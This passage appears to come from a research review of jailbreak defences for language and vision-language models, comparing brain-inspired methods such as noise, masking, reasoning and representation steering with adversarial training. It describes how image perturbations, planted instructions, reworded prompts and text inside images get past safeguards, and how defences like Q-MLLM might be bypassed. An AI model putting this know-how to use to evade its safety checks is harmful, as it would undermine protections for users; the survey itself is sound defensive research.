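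With AMIA, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 52.4% to 81.7% across three open models and four sets of jailbreaks. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about 2 points, and running time rose by about 14%. The tests used established attacks that were not designed to get around the masking. An attacker who knew how AMIA chooses which squares to mask could concentrate the perturbation in squares relevant to the request, which AMIA leaves visible.

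Zhang, Miao and colleagues also tested the parts separately on one model, using pictures altered to make it comply with harmful requests.

| Defence | Attacks that failed | Accuracy on an ordinary visual test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 64.3% |
| Masking three random squares | 58.6% | 59.3% |
| Masking the three least relevant squares | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| Stating the intention | 78.5% | 63.7% |
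| Stating the intention and masking the least relevant squares | 89.5% | 63.0% |

Masking carefully chosen squares preserved ordinary accuracy but stopped hardly any more attacks than masking random ones. Having the model state the user's intention added about 38 points, nearly twice as much as masking, even though the images carried the kind of perturbation that better vision is supposed to resist. The model could evidently still work out what the user wanted, and it often refused once it had put this into words. This fits the evidence from text that many jailbreaks are failures in deciding whether to refuse.

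### Giving pictures a fixed vocabulary

A language model chooses its word vectors from a fixed list, whereas a picture's vectors can take any value, which gives an attacker room for fine adjustments. Zhao, Li and colleagues remove that freedom. Their system, Q-MLLM, has a codebook of 16,000 vectors and replaces each patch vector h with the nearest entry:

h → e_k, where k is the entry with the smallest ‖h − e_k‖².

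A perturbation has no effect unless it changes which codebook entry is nearest to a vector. The system also replaces the summary vector, which other systems discard, with the nearest entry in a second codebook of 128 entries. If the team has linked that entry to a category such as weapons or pornography, the system refuses before the language model receives the picture.

Q-MLLM refused 98.4% of attempts on average across four kinds of image jailbreak, compared with 49.5% for LLaVA-1.5. The drawbacks were small: it took 4% to 6% longer to answer, and it scored about 4 points lower than LLaVA-1.5 on a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. It scored 5 points higher on science questions, though the two systems also have different underlying language models.

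The robustness figure is much less reliable. Q-MLLM refused every time against one gradient attack, whether the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, up to 16 or without limit. Zhao, Li and colleagues explain that the rounding blocks the gradient, which makes the defence gradient masking by design, and they show the attack progressing for about 250 steps before getting stuck. But they had to train the codebooks with an approximate gradient that passes through the rounding, and an attacker could use one too. Their further tests varied only the attack's step size. They did not test attacks that search without gradients, and say they can't guarantee robustness against them.

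Even if the rounding works as intended, it only makes pictures more like text, and people jailbreak language models with text all the time.

The scores for Q-MLLM and AMIA are not comparable with each other either. Both teams tested the undefended 7-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5 on two of the same benchmarks. On one, Zhao, Li and colleagues found that 43% of attacks failed, while Zhang, Miao and colleagues found that 84% did. On the other, the figures were 65% and 23%, respectively. Differences in how the teams ran and scored the tests evidently changed the results as much as many defences do.

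### Harm in plain view

An attacker can openly show the harmful part of a request in a picture, as a scene or as written words, while the typed message looks innocent. A person would see the same thing in the picture as the model does. A better encoder wouldn't prevent this, because the encoder has made no error.

Adversarial training like FARE is designed to preserve writing that appears in an image. It trains the encoder to match the original encoder's vector for the clean picture, and a clear photograph of a page of writing is a clean picture. A more robust encoder should therefore pass the words on more reliably.

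Zhao, Li and colleagues' tests show that a model can see an image correctly and still behave unsafely. When they asked undefended models to describe pictures from harmful categories, the models refused only about 1% of the time. A description that identifies the content is good evidence that the model saw it correctly. The figure exaggerates the danger, because the categories include alcohol, cigarettes and knives, and describing a glass of beer is harmless. But even for pornography, the refusal rate was under 5%. Q-MLLM raised the average to 75.9%, mostly by classifying the summary vector, a judgement about the content that has little to do with seeing it more accurately.

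Some defences do stop attacks that use legible pictures, but not by improving the model's vision. Zhao, Li and colleagues credit part of Q-MLLM's success to the rounding, which makes the harmful content less clear. A system that is safer because it reads less well would presumably also have more trouble with an ordinary invoice or road sign. AMIA stopped 99% of attacks on one set of legible pictures but only about 45% on another, where a simple safety reminder did better for one of the three models. Another approach that Zhang, Miao and colleagues tested converts the picture into a written caption, which can make the language model's existing safety training apply. This treats the problem as mismatched generalisation, in which the developer taught the model to refuse harmful text but not the same content in a picture.

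Separate filters have trouble with legible content too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Blind, Not Weak* that filters for multimodal models judge the surface form of an input and can miss a harmful request presented in another form, including as text inside an image. They built a defence that recovers the input's plain meaning and checks it again, then tested it against eleven forms of disguise and counted it as broken if any one worked. Closing one route mostly moved the successful attacks to another. Combining different families of defence made the system safer, but it then refused far too many requests to be usable.

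A much better vision encoder could therefore solve one part of the multimodal problem: pictures that look harmless to a person but change how the model interprets them or what it does. This part matters because users can't spot such pictures by looking at them. An attacker would then have to make the harmful content visible to people as well as the model, and the image input would be roughly as secure as the text input. Adversarially trained encoders are currently the best-supported way to achieve this, and no published test shows that adding a mechanism from the brain improves them.

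## Carrying the ideas over to text

Even a perfect vision encoder would not stop attacks made through text, so the larger question is whether lessons from biological vision can help protect against those too. Noise, selective looking and feedback all have rough counterparts in text, and researchers have tested several of these against jailbreaks. Most of those researchers did not take their ideas from the brain, however, so where their methods work, that is not necessarily evidence for biological inspiration.

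### Text has no small changes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only become a different token. Anyone who wants a text defence to tolerate "small" changes first has to decide what small means. The obvious measure is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ:

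d_H(S, S′) = number of positions i where Sᵢ ≠ S′ᵢ.

In vision, a perturbation budget of 8/255 more or less guarantees that a picture still looks the same to a person, so a defence can treat everything within the budget alike. No distance between strings gives that guarantee for meaning. "Do not open the valve" and "Do now open the valve" differ by one character but give opposite instructions, while "Keep the tap shut" means nearly the same as the first sentence but is worded very differently.

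One way round the problem is to alter the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, since these can change by any amount. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), describes a form of adversarial training that does this. But chatbot users can send only words, and attacks that use words are very different from attacks that alter vectors. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI let a simulated attacker use gradients to set some of the vectors directly. With no limit on length, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times their normal length, and a modest number of them made the attack succeed almost every time. When the team held a single vector to normal length, the best one was still fairly far from that of any real token. Inputs found with gradients often correspond to nothing a person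 could type, so the discreteness of text hampers attackers as well as defenders.

The table pairs mechanisms from vision with the closest things to them in text.

| Mechanism in vision | Closest counterpart in text | Tested on attacks against language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy neurons whose activity later areas pool | Random changes to several copies of a prompt, then a vote | Yes |
| Glimpses that leave out most of the picture | Deleting stretches of the prompt and checking the rest | Yes |
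| Copies at several resolutions | Paraphrases that keep the gist | Yes, but the likeness is loose |
| Feedback and longer processing | Reasoning before answering | Yes |
| Edge filters copied from V1 | Nothing obvious | There is nothing clear to test |

V1's filters are useful because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and sudden differences mark the edges of objects, but neighbouring words have no such relationship. Leaving out parts of the input also works less well for text. SAFER-AiD could fill in missing pixels from those around them, but a sentence that has lost the word "not" usually still reads normally, so the remaining words don't show that anything is missing.

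Deleting part of a prompt can still expose a suspicious part if a safety filter checks what remains. But a prompt of 200 tokens contains 20,100 unbroken stretches, and any of them might be the part to remove. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) call one such method promising but too slow for most jailbreaks, because it needs more computation as the prompt gets longer.

### Altered copies and a vote

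SmoothLLM itself is the best-known attempt to use noise and pooling in text. It comes from randomized smoothing, the method that classifies many noisy copies of a picture, and not from neuroscience. The defence goes around an existing model and works as follows:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A separate check decides whether each answer is harmful, and the majority wins.
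4. The system returns one of the answers that agrees with the majority.

SmoothLLM relies on the brittleness of the meaningless strings that automated searches produce. One such search succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both open models. With more than six copies of the prompt, SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1%.

The arithmetic of voting explains both this success and its limits. If each copy independently gets a safe answer with probability α, and N is odd, the chance of a safe majority is

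P = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With 11 copies, at least six have to be safe. If α is 0.7, a safe majority appears about 92% of the time. If α is 0.5, the vote changes nothing. If α is 0.1, a safe majority appears about three times in 10,000. Voting magnifies whatever the model already tends to do with slightly damaged text.

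A meaningless string belongs with the first case, because a few wrong characters usually break it. A harmful request reworded as a plausible story belongs with the last, because a reader can follow a paragraph with one wrong letter in every twenty, and a capable language model usually can too. The story therefore stays readable in nearly every copy, and if it worked on the model once, it will probably work again. Garbling the text enough to make the story unreadable would also make honest users' requests unreadable.

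Robey and colleagues tested prompts that another language model had reworded. The defence halved the attacks' success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. That is better than we would expect in the pessimistic case, so many of these prompts must have depended partly on their exact wording, or else the damage to the prompts made the answers less useful. But an attacker can largely make up for a halved success rate by trying more times.

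The method lowers accuracy for honest users too. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. The system also has to produce 20 answers instead of one.

Robey and colleagues deserve some credit for trying an adaptive attack, which is roughly what the tests of FDT and Q-MLLM lacked. Random character changes have no gradient, so they attacked a smoother substitute and transferred the results. The new attack did no better than one computed on the undefended model. The defence may be strong, or the substitute may have been a poor guide. Either way, an attacker who can use plausible rewording has an easier option.

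Later defences added the noise elsewhere. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes with changes that preserve meaning, because the random changes gave only moderate protection against reworded attacks and harmed ordinary performance. Paraphrasing distorts honest requests less, but it can also preserve the attacker's story. Zaremba and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that an attacker may find a prompt whose paraphrase is the original attack.

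*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the token vectors, which makes it the closest text counterpart to VOneNet's noisy front end. It also points out that most related jailbreak defences need a second language model to paraphrase prompts or judge answers, and that developers would then have to defend that second model too.

The simplest way to imitate how people ignore meaningless strings is a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In Robey and colleagues' comparison, such a filter also reduced the automated search's success to nearly zero, without adding noise or taking a vote. But it reduced the success of reworded prompts by only 32%, compared with 60% for SmoothLLM.

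### Reasoning before answering

Kar and colleagues found that monkeys' brains took longer to identify an object in a hard picture, probably because feedback needed time to act. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also do extra processing on hard inputs. But feedback can revise activity in early visual areas while an animal is still looking, whereas most language models add text after the prompt and cannot change how they first encoded the prompt.

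Zaremba and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with varying amounts of computation for reasoning and no adversarial training for the tasks. In the simplest tests, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked section that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker used that section to try to plant a wrong answer. They also tested a version of o1 that accepts images on altered pictures.

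| Task | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with planted instructions | Attack success tended towards zero |
| Answering questions from web pages with planted instructions | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
| Harmful requests with a fixed set of known jailbreaks | Robustness rose almost steadily |
| Harmful requests that an automated attacker could rephrase freely | Little evidence of any improvement |
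| Naming objects in altered pictures | Errors fell, but remained common |

The failure with freely rephrased requests is the most relevant to jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues attribute it to ambiguous rules rather than weak reasoning. The same information can have harmless and harmful uses, so once an attacker removes the obvious bad intent from a request, a helpful answer may no longer break any policy. This is a fair account of the test, but the same ambiguity is a problem in real attacks. More thought helps a model apply a clear rule, but many attackers look for places where the rule is unclear.

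Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all averaged about 16. These averages rest on only 20 successful prompts per level, so the trend is believable but the exact figures are imprecise. Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs is helpful, but it is a much weaker result than the near-zero attack success rates in arithmetic.

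Attacks tended to succeed more often when a model reasoned for much longer than usual at a given setting. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. They also found that an attacker could sometimes get a model to reason less, which made o1-mini considerably easier to attack.

Tests on open models support the distinction between clear rules and contested requests. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens in 12 models. The prompts told the models to ignore planted instructions, and longer reasoning apparently helped them do so. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of these instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Reasoning length made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at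 every length.

This comparison counts only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning for unsafe content, they found that longer reasoning made models less robust. One model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%, partly because every extra step is another chance to write something unsafe. This matters most for systems that show users their reasoning or act on it before the reasoning is finished.

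Other teams found that reasoning can also make final answers less safe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on about 2,000 harmful requests, with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the smallest model and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the largest. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 were also safest with reasoning disabled. Wu and colleagues saw no such harm, perhaps because even their shortest setting allowed some reasoning and they used different requests.

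Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) offer an explanation in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* for why reasoning has so little effect on refusals. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning in four open models. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The word itself was almost useless for prediction, so the information was in the hidden state. This information appeared suddenly towards the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

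They then measured how often the outcome changed later. They cut the reasoning off at some point, generated eight answers from there, and computed

V = average of 4q(1 − q),

where q is the share of the eight answers that were refusals. V is 1 if refusals and answers are evenly split and 0 if all eight agree. After only a fifth of the reasoning, V was already below 0.2 in every model. Much of the text looked like deliberation, with sentences leaning first towards refusing and then towards answering, but about 74% of these swings came when the outcome was already practically settled.

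An early decision can be fine when a request is easy. But turning reasoning on did not give any of the four models a better overall balance. Each either refused more harmful requests or wrongly refused fewer harmless ones, and none did both. Ri and colleagues did not study jailbreaks specifically, and their models are much smaller than frontier models. Still, the pattern differs from late processing in monkey vision, where the extra time appears to produce new information.

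Reasoning and robust vision may help most when combined. On a set of altered pictures, the error rate of the version of o1 that accepts images fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), including Stanislav Fort, argue that reasoning cannot help a model that has misread the picture too badly to follow its instructions.

One test of this idea used three related multimodal models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each prompt told the model to ignore any writing in a picture, and a white-box attacker altered the picture by up to 16/255 to make the model obey the writing. The instruction gave the undefended model no protection and made little difference to the moderately robust one. For the most robust model, it raised the attacker's loss, a measure of how far the attack was from success, from 12.4 to 21.1.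 Each setting had only two runs. In another test, a reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning at first, but significantly more once its vision encoder had been adversarially trained.

These experiments suggest that improving a vision encoder makes later safeguards more effective. All the robustness in them came from adversarial training, so they give no reason to prefer biological methods.

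### Reading and steering internal states

Neuroscientists disagree about how much to look for meaning in single neurons and how much in the joint activity of many. Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering in 2023, citing the second approach, known in cognitive neuroscience as the population view. Their method treats a concept such as honesty or harm as a direction in a language model's hidden states, rather than looking for a single unit that represents it.

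The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. In *NeuroArmor*, a jailbreak defence, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pair each harmful prompt aᵢ with a safe version bᵢ and compute

v = d / ‖d‖, where d = average of [ h(bᵢ) − h(aᵢ) ],

and h is the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Suppose a model had hidden states of only two numbers. If two harmful prompts gave (1, 5) and (3, 5), and their safe versions gave (5, 2) and (7, 2), the average difference would be (4, −3). Its length is 5, so v would be (0.8, −0.6). To read a new prompt, the developer multiplies its hidden state by v, number by number, and adds the results. A state of (6, 2) gives 3.6, on the safe side, and (2, 5) gives −1.4, on the harmful side. To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of v to the hidden state while the model is running.

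The earlier experiments used directions of this kind to show that models often recognise harm. Using them to defend a model is harder. As a baseline for their own system, Lin and colleagues steered Llama 3 (8B) towards safety on every prompt, which cut the success rate of 2,416 jailbreak prompts from 41.6% to 23.9%. Almost all of the improvement came from two of the nine kinds of attack, one that encoded requests and one that translated them into a language less common in training data. In a separate test, the success rate of attacks spread over several turns fell only from 83.7% to 80.3%.

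That pattern fits mismatched generalisation. If safety training did not cover a format, pushing the model towards refusal compensates for that gap, while the same push does little against an attack in ordinary language. But Lin and colleagues counted every unblocked answer as a successful attack, even if it was useless to an attacker. A small model may well produce nonsense in response to an encoded request, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

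Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, build the same idea into training. As Zhao, Li and Sun explain, the developer trains the model so that harmful internal states point at right angles to their original directions, which gives the new and original states a cosine similarity of zero. The later layers should then no longer receive the pattern that would have led to a harmful answer. Circuit breakers target the internal states that lead to harmful answers, whatever the request looks like, while ordinary refusal training teaches a response to particular requests.

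Rerouting is an attractive way to deal with unfamiliar wording, but its training has to cover the internal states that lead to harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that persuasive rewording often kept a request's harmfulness from showing up in the models' internal states, and a request that produces an unusual state might also escape the rerouting. The tests that matter are therefore attacks designed with the rerouting in mind, including long conversations and direct changes to token vectors, because standard attacks made many image defences look stronger than they were.

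Probes are the least intrusive of these tools, because they only read the hidden state. They resemble the linear decoders that Bok and colleagues used on brain scans. The probe that Ri and colleagues trained could give a warning before the model had written a word. Developers can use such warnings in their filters, provided the probe still works when an attacker is trying to fool both the probe and the model.

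Researchers can do things to a language model that nobody can do to a brain. They can switch off any unit, repeat exactly the same input and measure the difference. Zhao, Li and Sun estimate the effect of a unit x on a harmful outcome y as

E[y | x switched on] − E[y | x switched off],

where E is an average. In the models they tested, only 1% to 2% of units had a clear effect on safety, mostly in layers 2 to 12. A neuroscientist would recognise this as a very precise lesion experiment. It could help a developer protect the important units, although it would also tell an attacker with access to the weights where to aim.

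### A global workspace in a language model

The most direct recent borrowing from neuroscience comes from a theory of consciousness, not from research on vision. According to global neuronal workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and inaccessible, but people can report and reason with a small part of it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in a language model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits the brain theory with inspiring much of the work.

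Gurnee and colleagues call their method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of slopes showing how each output changes with each input. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) summarises it as a measure of how each piece of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. The lens picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting representations the J-space and argue that it plays a role like that of the brain's workspace.

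Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the workspace in a band of the model's middle layers. They helped develop the original theory, so they know what such a claim requires. They also exchanged drafts and questions with one of the study's researchers in May and June 2026, and the study changed partly in response, so they are closer to it than an ordinary reviewer.

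The Jacobian lens from the workspace study might help researchers understand jailbreaks in which a model registers harm but answers anyway. It could show whether the harm signal reaches the part of the model that can report and reason about it, or influences the answer only in the background. That would help developers choose a remedy, though they would still have to design it and test it against attackers.

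### Borrowed names and borrowed methods

Some defences take little from neuroscience beyond a name. NeuroArmor writes three safe versions of each prompt and compares the model's hidden state on the original with its states on these versions. If they differ too much, it steers the model towards either refusal or a harmless interpretation. On Llama 3, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 41.6% to 1.6% and the share of harmless prompts wrongly blocked from 30.3% to 22.1%. In a separate test of attacks spread over several turns, which the system handles with hand-written rules, 13.8% still succeeded. The comparison of hidden states comes from representation engineering, and Lin and colleagues do not base any part of the design on a mechanism in the nervous system.

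*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that displays how signs of harm develop from layer to layer in a model and which "neurons" contribute to a refusal. Each neuron is a row of numbers in one of the model's tables of weights. Specialists can disable some neurons to see what changes. One difficulty the program addresses is that many of the neurons involved in safety also contribute to general ability, so interfering with them can make the model worse at everything else. These experiments broadly resemble those of neuroscientists, but NeuroBreak's neurons are not models of biological ones.

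Whether a borrowed method of analysis counts as biological inspiration is partly a matter of definition. Mineault and colleagues classify such methods under assurance, which means checking that a system works as intended, rather than under robustness. The distinction is sensible because a neuroscientist's method might help a developer find a fault in a language model even if human perception were fragile.

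There is a decent case for counting at least some of these contributions as biological inspiration. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying systems that nobody designed or documented, and large language models present a similar difficulty. Representation engineering started from the population view, and the workspace study probably would not exist without the theory behind it. But the difference of two averages is elementary statistics, and an engineer could have arrived at it without knowing any neuroscience. These contributions are relevant to deciding whether to fund neuroscientists to work on AI safety, but not to deciding whether to build a visual circuit into a language model.

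None of the text defences described here copies a circuit from the visual system, and none of these experiments shows such a circuit stopping a text jailbreak. Neural noise would probably be the easiest feature of the visual system to try. A developer could add noise to a model's token vectors that grows with the size of the signal, as it does in V1, and compare it with constant noise that reduces ordinary performance by the same amount. Su and Kempe's comparison for images did not match the two kinds of noise in this way.

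## Cost, scale and the defences already in use

A brain-inspired defence that protected a frontier model would still have to do so without using too much computation or reducing performance too much. It would also have to improve on defences that developers already use, including adversarial training for images, which takes a lot of computation, and safety classifiers for text, which now take very little.

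### Why spikes and feedback suit today's chips badly

Developers train large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once in step with a clock. Language models suit GPUs well because each layer multiplies the vectors for all the tokens in a training text by the same table of weights, so the chip can process the tokens together.

A biological neuron collects charge over time and sends a brief pulse, or spike, when the charge reaches a threshold. A common simplified model of this is

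v_(t+1) = λ · v_t − θ · s_t + x_(t+1), where s_t = 1 if v_t ≥ θ and 0 otherwise.

Here v is the neuron's charge, x is the new input, θ is the threshold, and λ is the share of charge that remains after leakage. Each step depends on whether the neuron fired at the previous step, so the steps have to run one after another, which leaves most of a GPU idle. The hard threshold also makes training difficult because it blocks the gradient.

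Recurrence is faster in some language models, which update a running memory of the text by simple addition, S_t = S_(t−1) + u_t, where u_t is the contribution of token t. A chip can add up separate stretches of text at the same time and then combine the totals. The spiking neuron's threshold prevents this, and the feedback loops of the visual cortex presumably cause a similar problem, since they also apply a nonlinear step on every pass.

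Irregular sampling is also inefficient because chips fetch data from memory in blocks, so a system that needs only a few scattered values may still have to fetch nearly everything. Defences that take a series of glimpses must also process each one before choosing the next.

### SpikingBrain

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest attempt covered here to put brain-like mechanisms into a language model. The team, based mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built models with 7 and 76 billion weights by replacing parts of Qwen2.5-7B, an existing open model. Retraining took about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2% of what training from scratch would typically need.

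The new models compress earlier text into a running memory, which the team compares to human memory, and encode their internal activity as spikes. For each layer input x, the encoding works as follows:

1. Set a threshold θ equal to the average size of the inputs divided by 3.
2. Divide x by θ and round to the nearest whole number, n.
3. Write n in binary and send one digit per time step. A 1 is a spike and a 0 is silence, and negative numbers use negative spikes.

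If the average size is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2. An input of 1.0 then gives n = 5, or 101 in binary, which takes two spikes over three steps. An input of 0.05 rounds to zero and produces no spikes.

The 7-billion-weight model needed an average of 1.13 spikes per value, and 18.4% of its channels produced no spikes. On a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits are idle until a spike arrives, each spike would trigger an addition instead of a multiplication. Pan and colleagues estimate that this would use 1.13 × 0.03, or about 0.034 picojoules, per operation. An ordinary operation uses 0.23 picojoules with 8-bit integers and 1.5 with the 16-bit numbers common in AI. Pan and colleagues describe these estimates as idealised because they leave out the chip's control circuits and the energy needed to fetch memory in blocks.

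On a GPU, the model uses the whole number n instead of spikes, so this part of the design amounts to rounding. The team tested the parts separately on a smaller model.

| Version | General knowledge test (MMLU) | Delay before the first token of the answer, 128,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.8% | 12.6 seconds |
| Spikes only | 61.2% | 12.6 seconds |
| New memory only | 56.1% | 4.7 seconds |
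| Both | 54.9% | 4.7 seconds |

The new memory accounts for all the extra speed, including the headline claim that SpikingBrain starts answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster than the original. That figure is extrapolated, and the largest measured gain was 26.5 times, at 1 million tokens. The 7-billion-weight model recovered nearly 90% of the original's performance, and the larger model came closer. But a compressed memory can lose details. In a related test of finding one fact in an 8,000-token text, accuracy fell from 98% to 44%.

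*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the loss. Its converted model has 5 billion weights and kept more than 95% of the original's average performance on general tests. Converting a text version and one that accepts images took fewer than 7,000 GPU hours in total. In a simulated chip design, spikes used 46% to 48% less power than ordinary 8-bit integers, whereas the idealised estimate for the first model was an 85% energy saving. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one covers a chip design and the other a single operation, but overheads of the kind left out of the earlier estimate could easily explain much of the difference. For GPUs, the new model has a separate number format that does not use spikes.

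SpikingBrain therefore shows that developers can add some brain-inspired parts to an existing model at modest cost. It provides no evidence about robustness, since Pan and colleagues report only standard accuracy, speed, memory and energy. They advise users to add their own guardrails and moderation filters. Anyone who tests these models against attacks will also need to check for gradient masking, because rounding blocks gradients here much as it did in Q-MLLM.

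### Sutton's argument and the neuroscientists' reply

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, gives a more general reason to doubt brain-like designs. Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. As computation gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-built systems. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones such as edge detectors. He recommends building in methods that can make discoveries rather than what people have already discovered.

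VOneNet is close to what Sutton warns against, because its designers fixed the filters in advance from measurements of monkey neurons. Neural-data regularization fits his advice better, since the network learns from data, but neural recordings are growing much more slowly than the computation used for AI.

Anthony Zador and other neuroscientists reply in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) that many of the successful general methods came from the brain. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons. The visual cortex inspired the layout of convolutional networks, and reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, drew on studies of animal learning.

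The cited history is accurate, but it supports a fairly loose kind of borrowing. Convolutional networks kept the idea of applying the same small filters across the whole image, but learned the filters through training. Engineers kept what ran well on their machines and dropped most of the biological detail. This history is a good reason to keep looking to the brain for general ideas, but a much weaker reason to copy measured properties of V1.

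Some neuroscientists seem to accept part of this. Mineault and colleagues, including Zador, say they focus on "scalable approaches anchored in data". They expect detailed physical simulations of the brain to be many years away and computationally very inefficient. But they warn that studying only its general goals and algorithms could miss details that make the brain robust.

Sutton's examples mostly involve average performance or beating an opponent who plays by the rules. Defending a model against an attacker who searches for its worst errors is a different problem, and the examples don't show that more computation will solve it.

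### Whether larger models become more like the brain

If networks became more brain-like as they grew, developers would get any benefit from the resemblance without extra work. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf tested whether this happens in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) by training several hundred networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. Larger networks trained on more data behaved more like people when recognising objects, but the match between their internal activity and recordings from the primate visual system improved at first and then levelled off.

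In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Drew Linsley and colleagues found that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting the responses of neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex. This was partly because the networks relied on different features of the images than the neurons did. The two studies differ on whether the match levels off or declines, but neither supports the hope that scale alone will reproduce the visual cortex.

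Advocates of biological inspiration can argue that it still has something to add. Linsley and colleagues found that training networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do removed the trade-off between accuracy and resemblance to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. People's judgements about which parts matter are far easier to collect than recordings from monkeys.

A sceptic could answer that networks have learned to behave more like people without matching biological neurons any better, so neurons may not be the right thing to copy. Neither study settles what this means for security, because brain scores have poorly predicted which networks withstand attacks.

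### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

When a brain-inspired system does well, its biologically inspired features may contribute little to the result. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues introduced in June 2025, has a brain-inspired design with separate high-level and low-level modules. With only 27 million weights and 1,000 training tasks, it reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

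ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on its hidden puzzles and published the results as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). According to a summary, *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, HRM scored 32% on these puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. That was still impressive for such a small model. But the testers found that the hierarchy gave it very little advantage over an ordinary transformer of similar size. Most of the performance came from an outer loop, in which the model feeds its result back in and refines it several times.

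*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two such analyses and treats the separate modules as inessential. Its improved version of HRM raised accuracy on very hard sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%.

The hierarchy set HRM's design apart. Repeated refinement, the part that helped, could also be called biological because it resembles feedback in the cortex, but engineers have long used iterative methods without reference to the brain. These tests all measured puzzle-solving, so they are not evidence about robustness. They do show why a brain-inspired defence needs to be compared with a model of the same size that lacks the biological part. Scrambled recordings and random glimpses were similar controls in the vision experiments, and a good share of the benefit remained with them too.

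### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training is the main alternative for images, and its cost gives biological methods their best opening. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how its results improve with scale. They trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network and the number and quality of the artificial pictures that supplemented the original data. With perfect artificial pictures, the loss under attack follows

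L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E doesn't shrink, so it sets a floor that no amount of computation can get below.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to better divide computation between network size and data. One of their networks beat the previous record by about a percentage point, using the same training computation and less than a third as many weights. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, about 3 points above the previous record.

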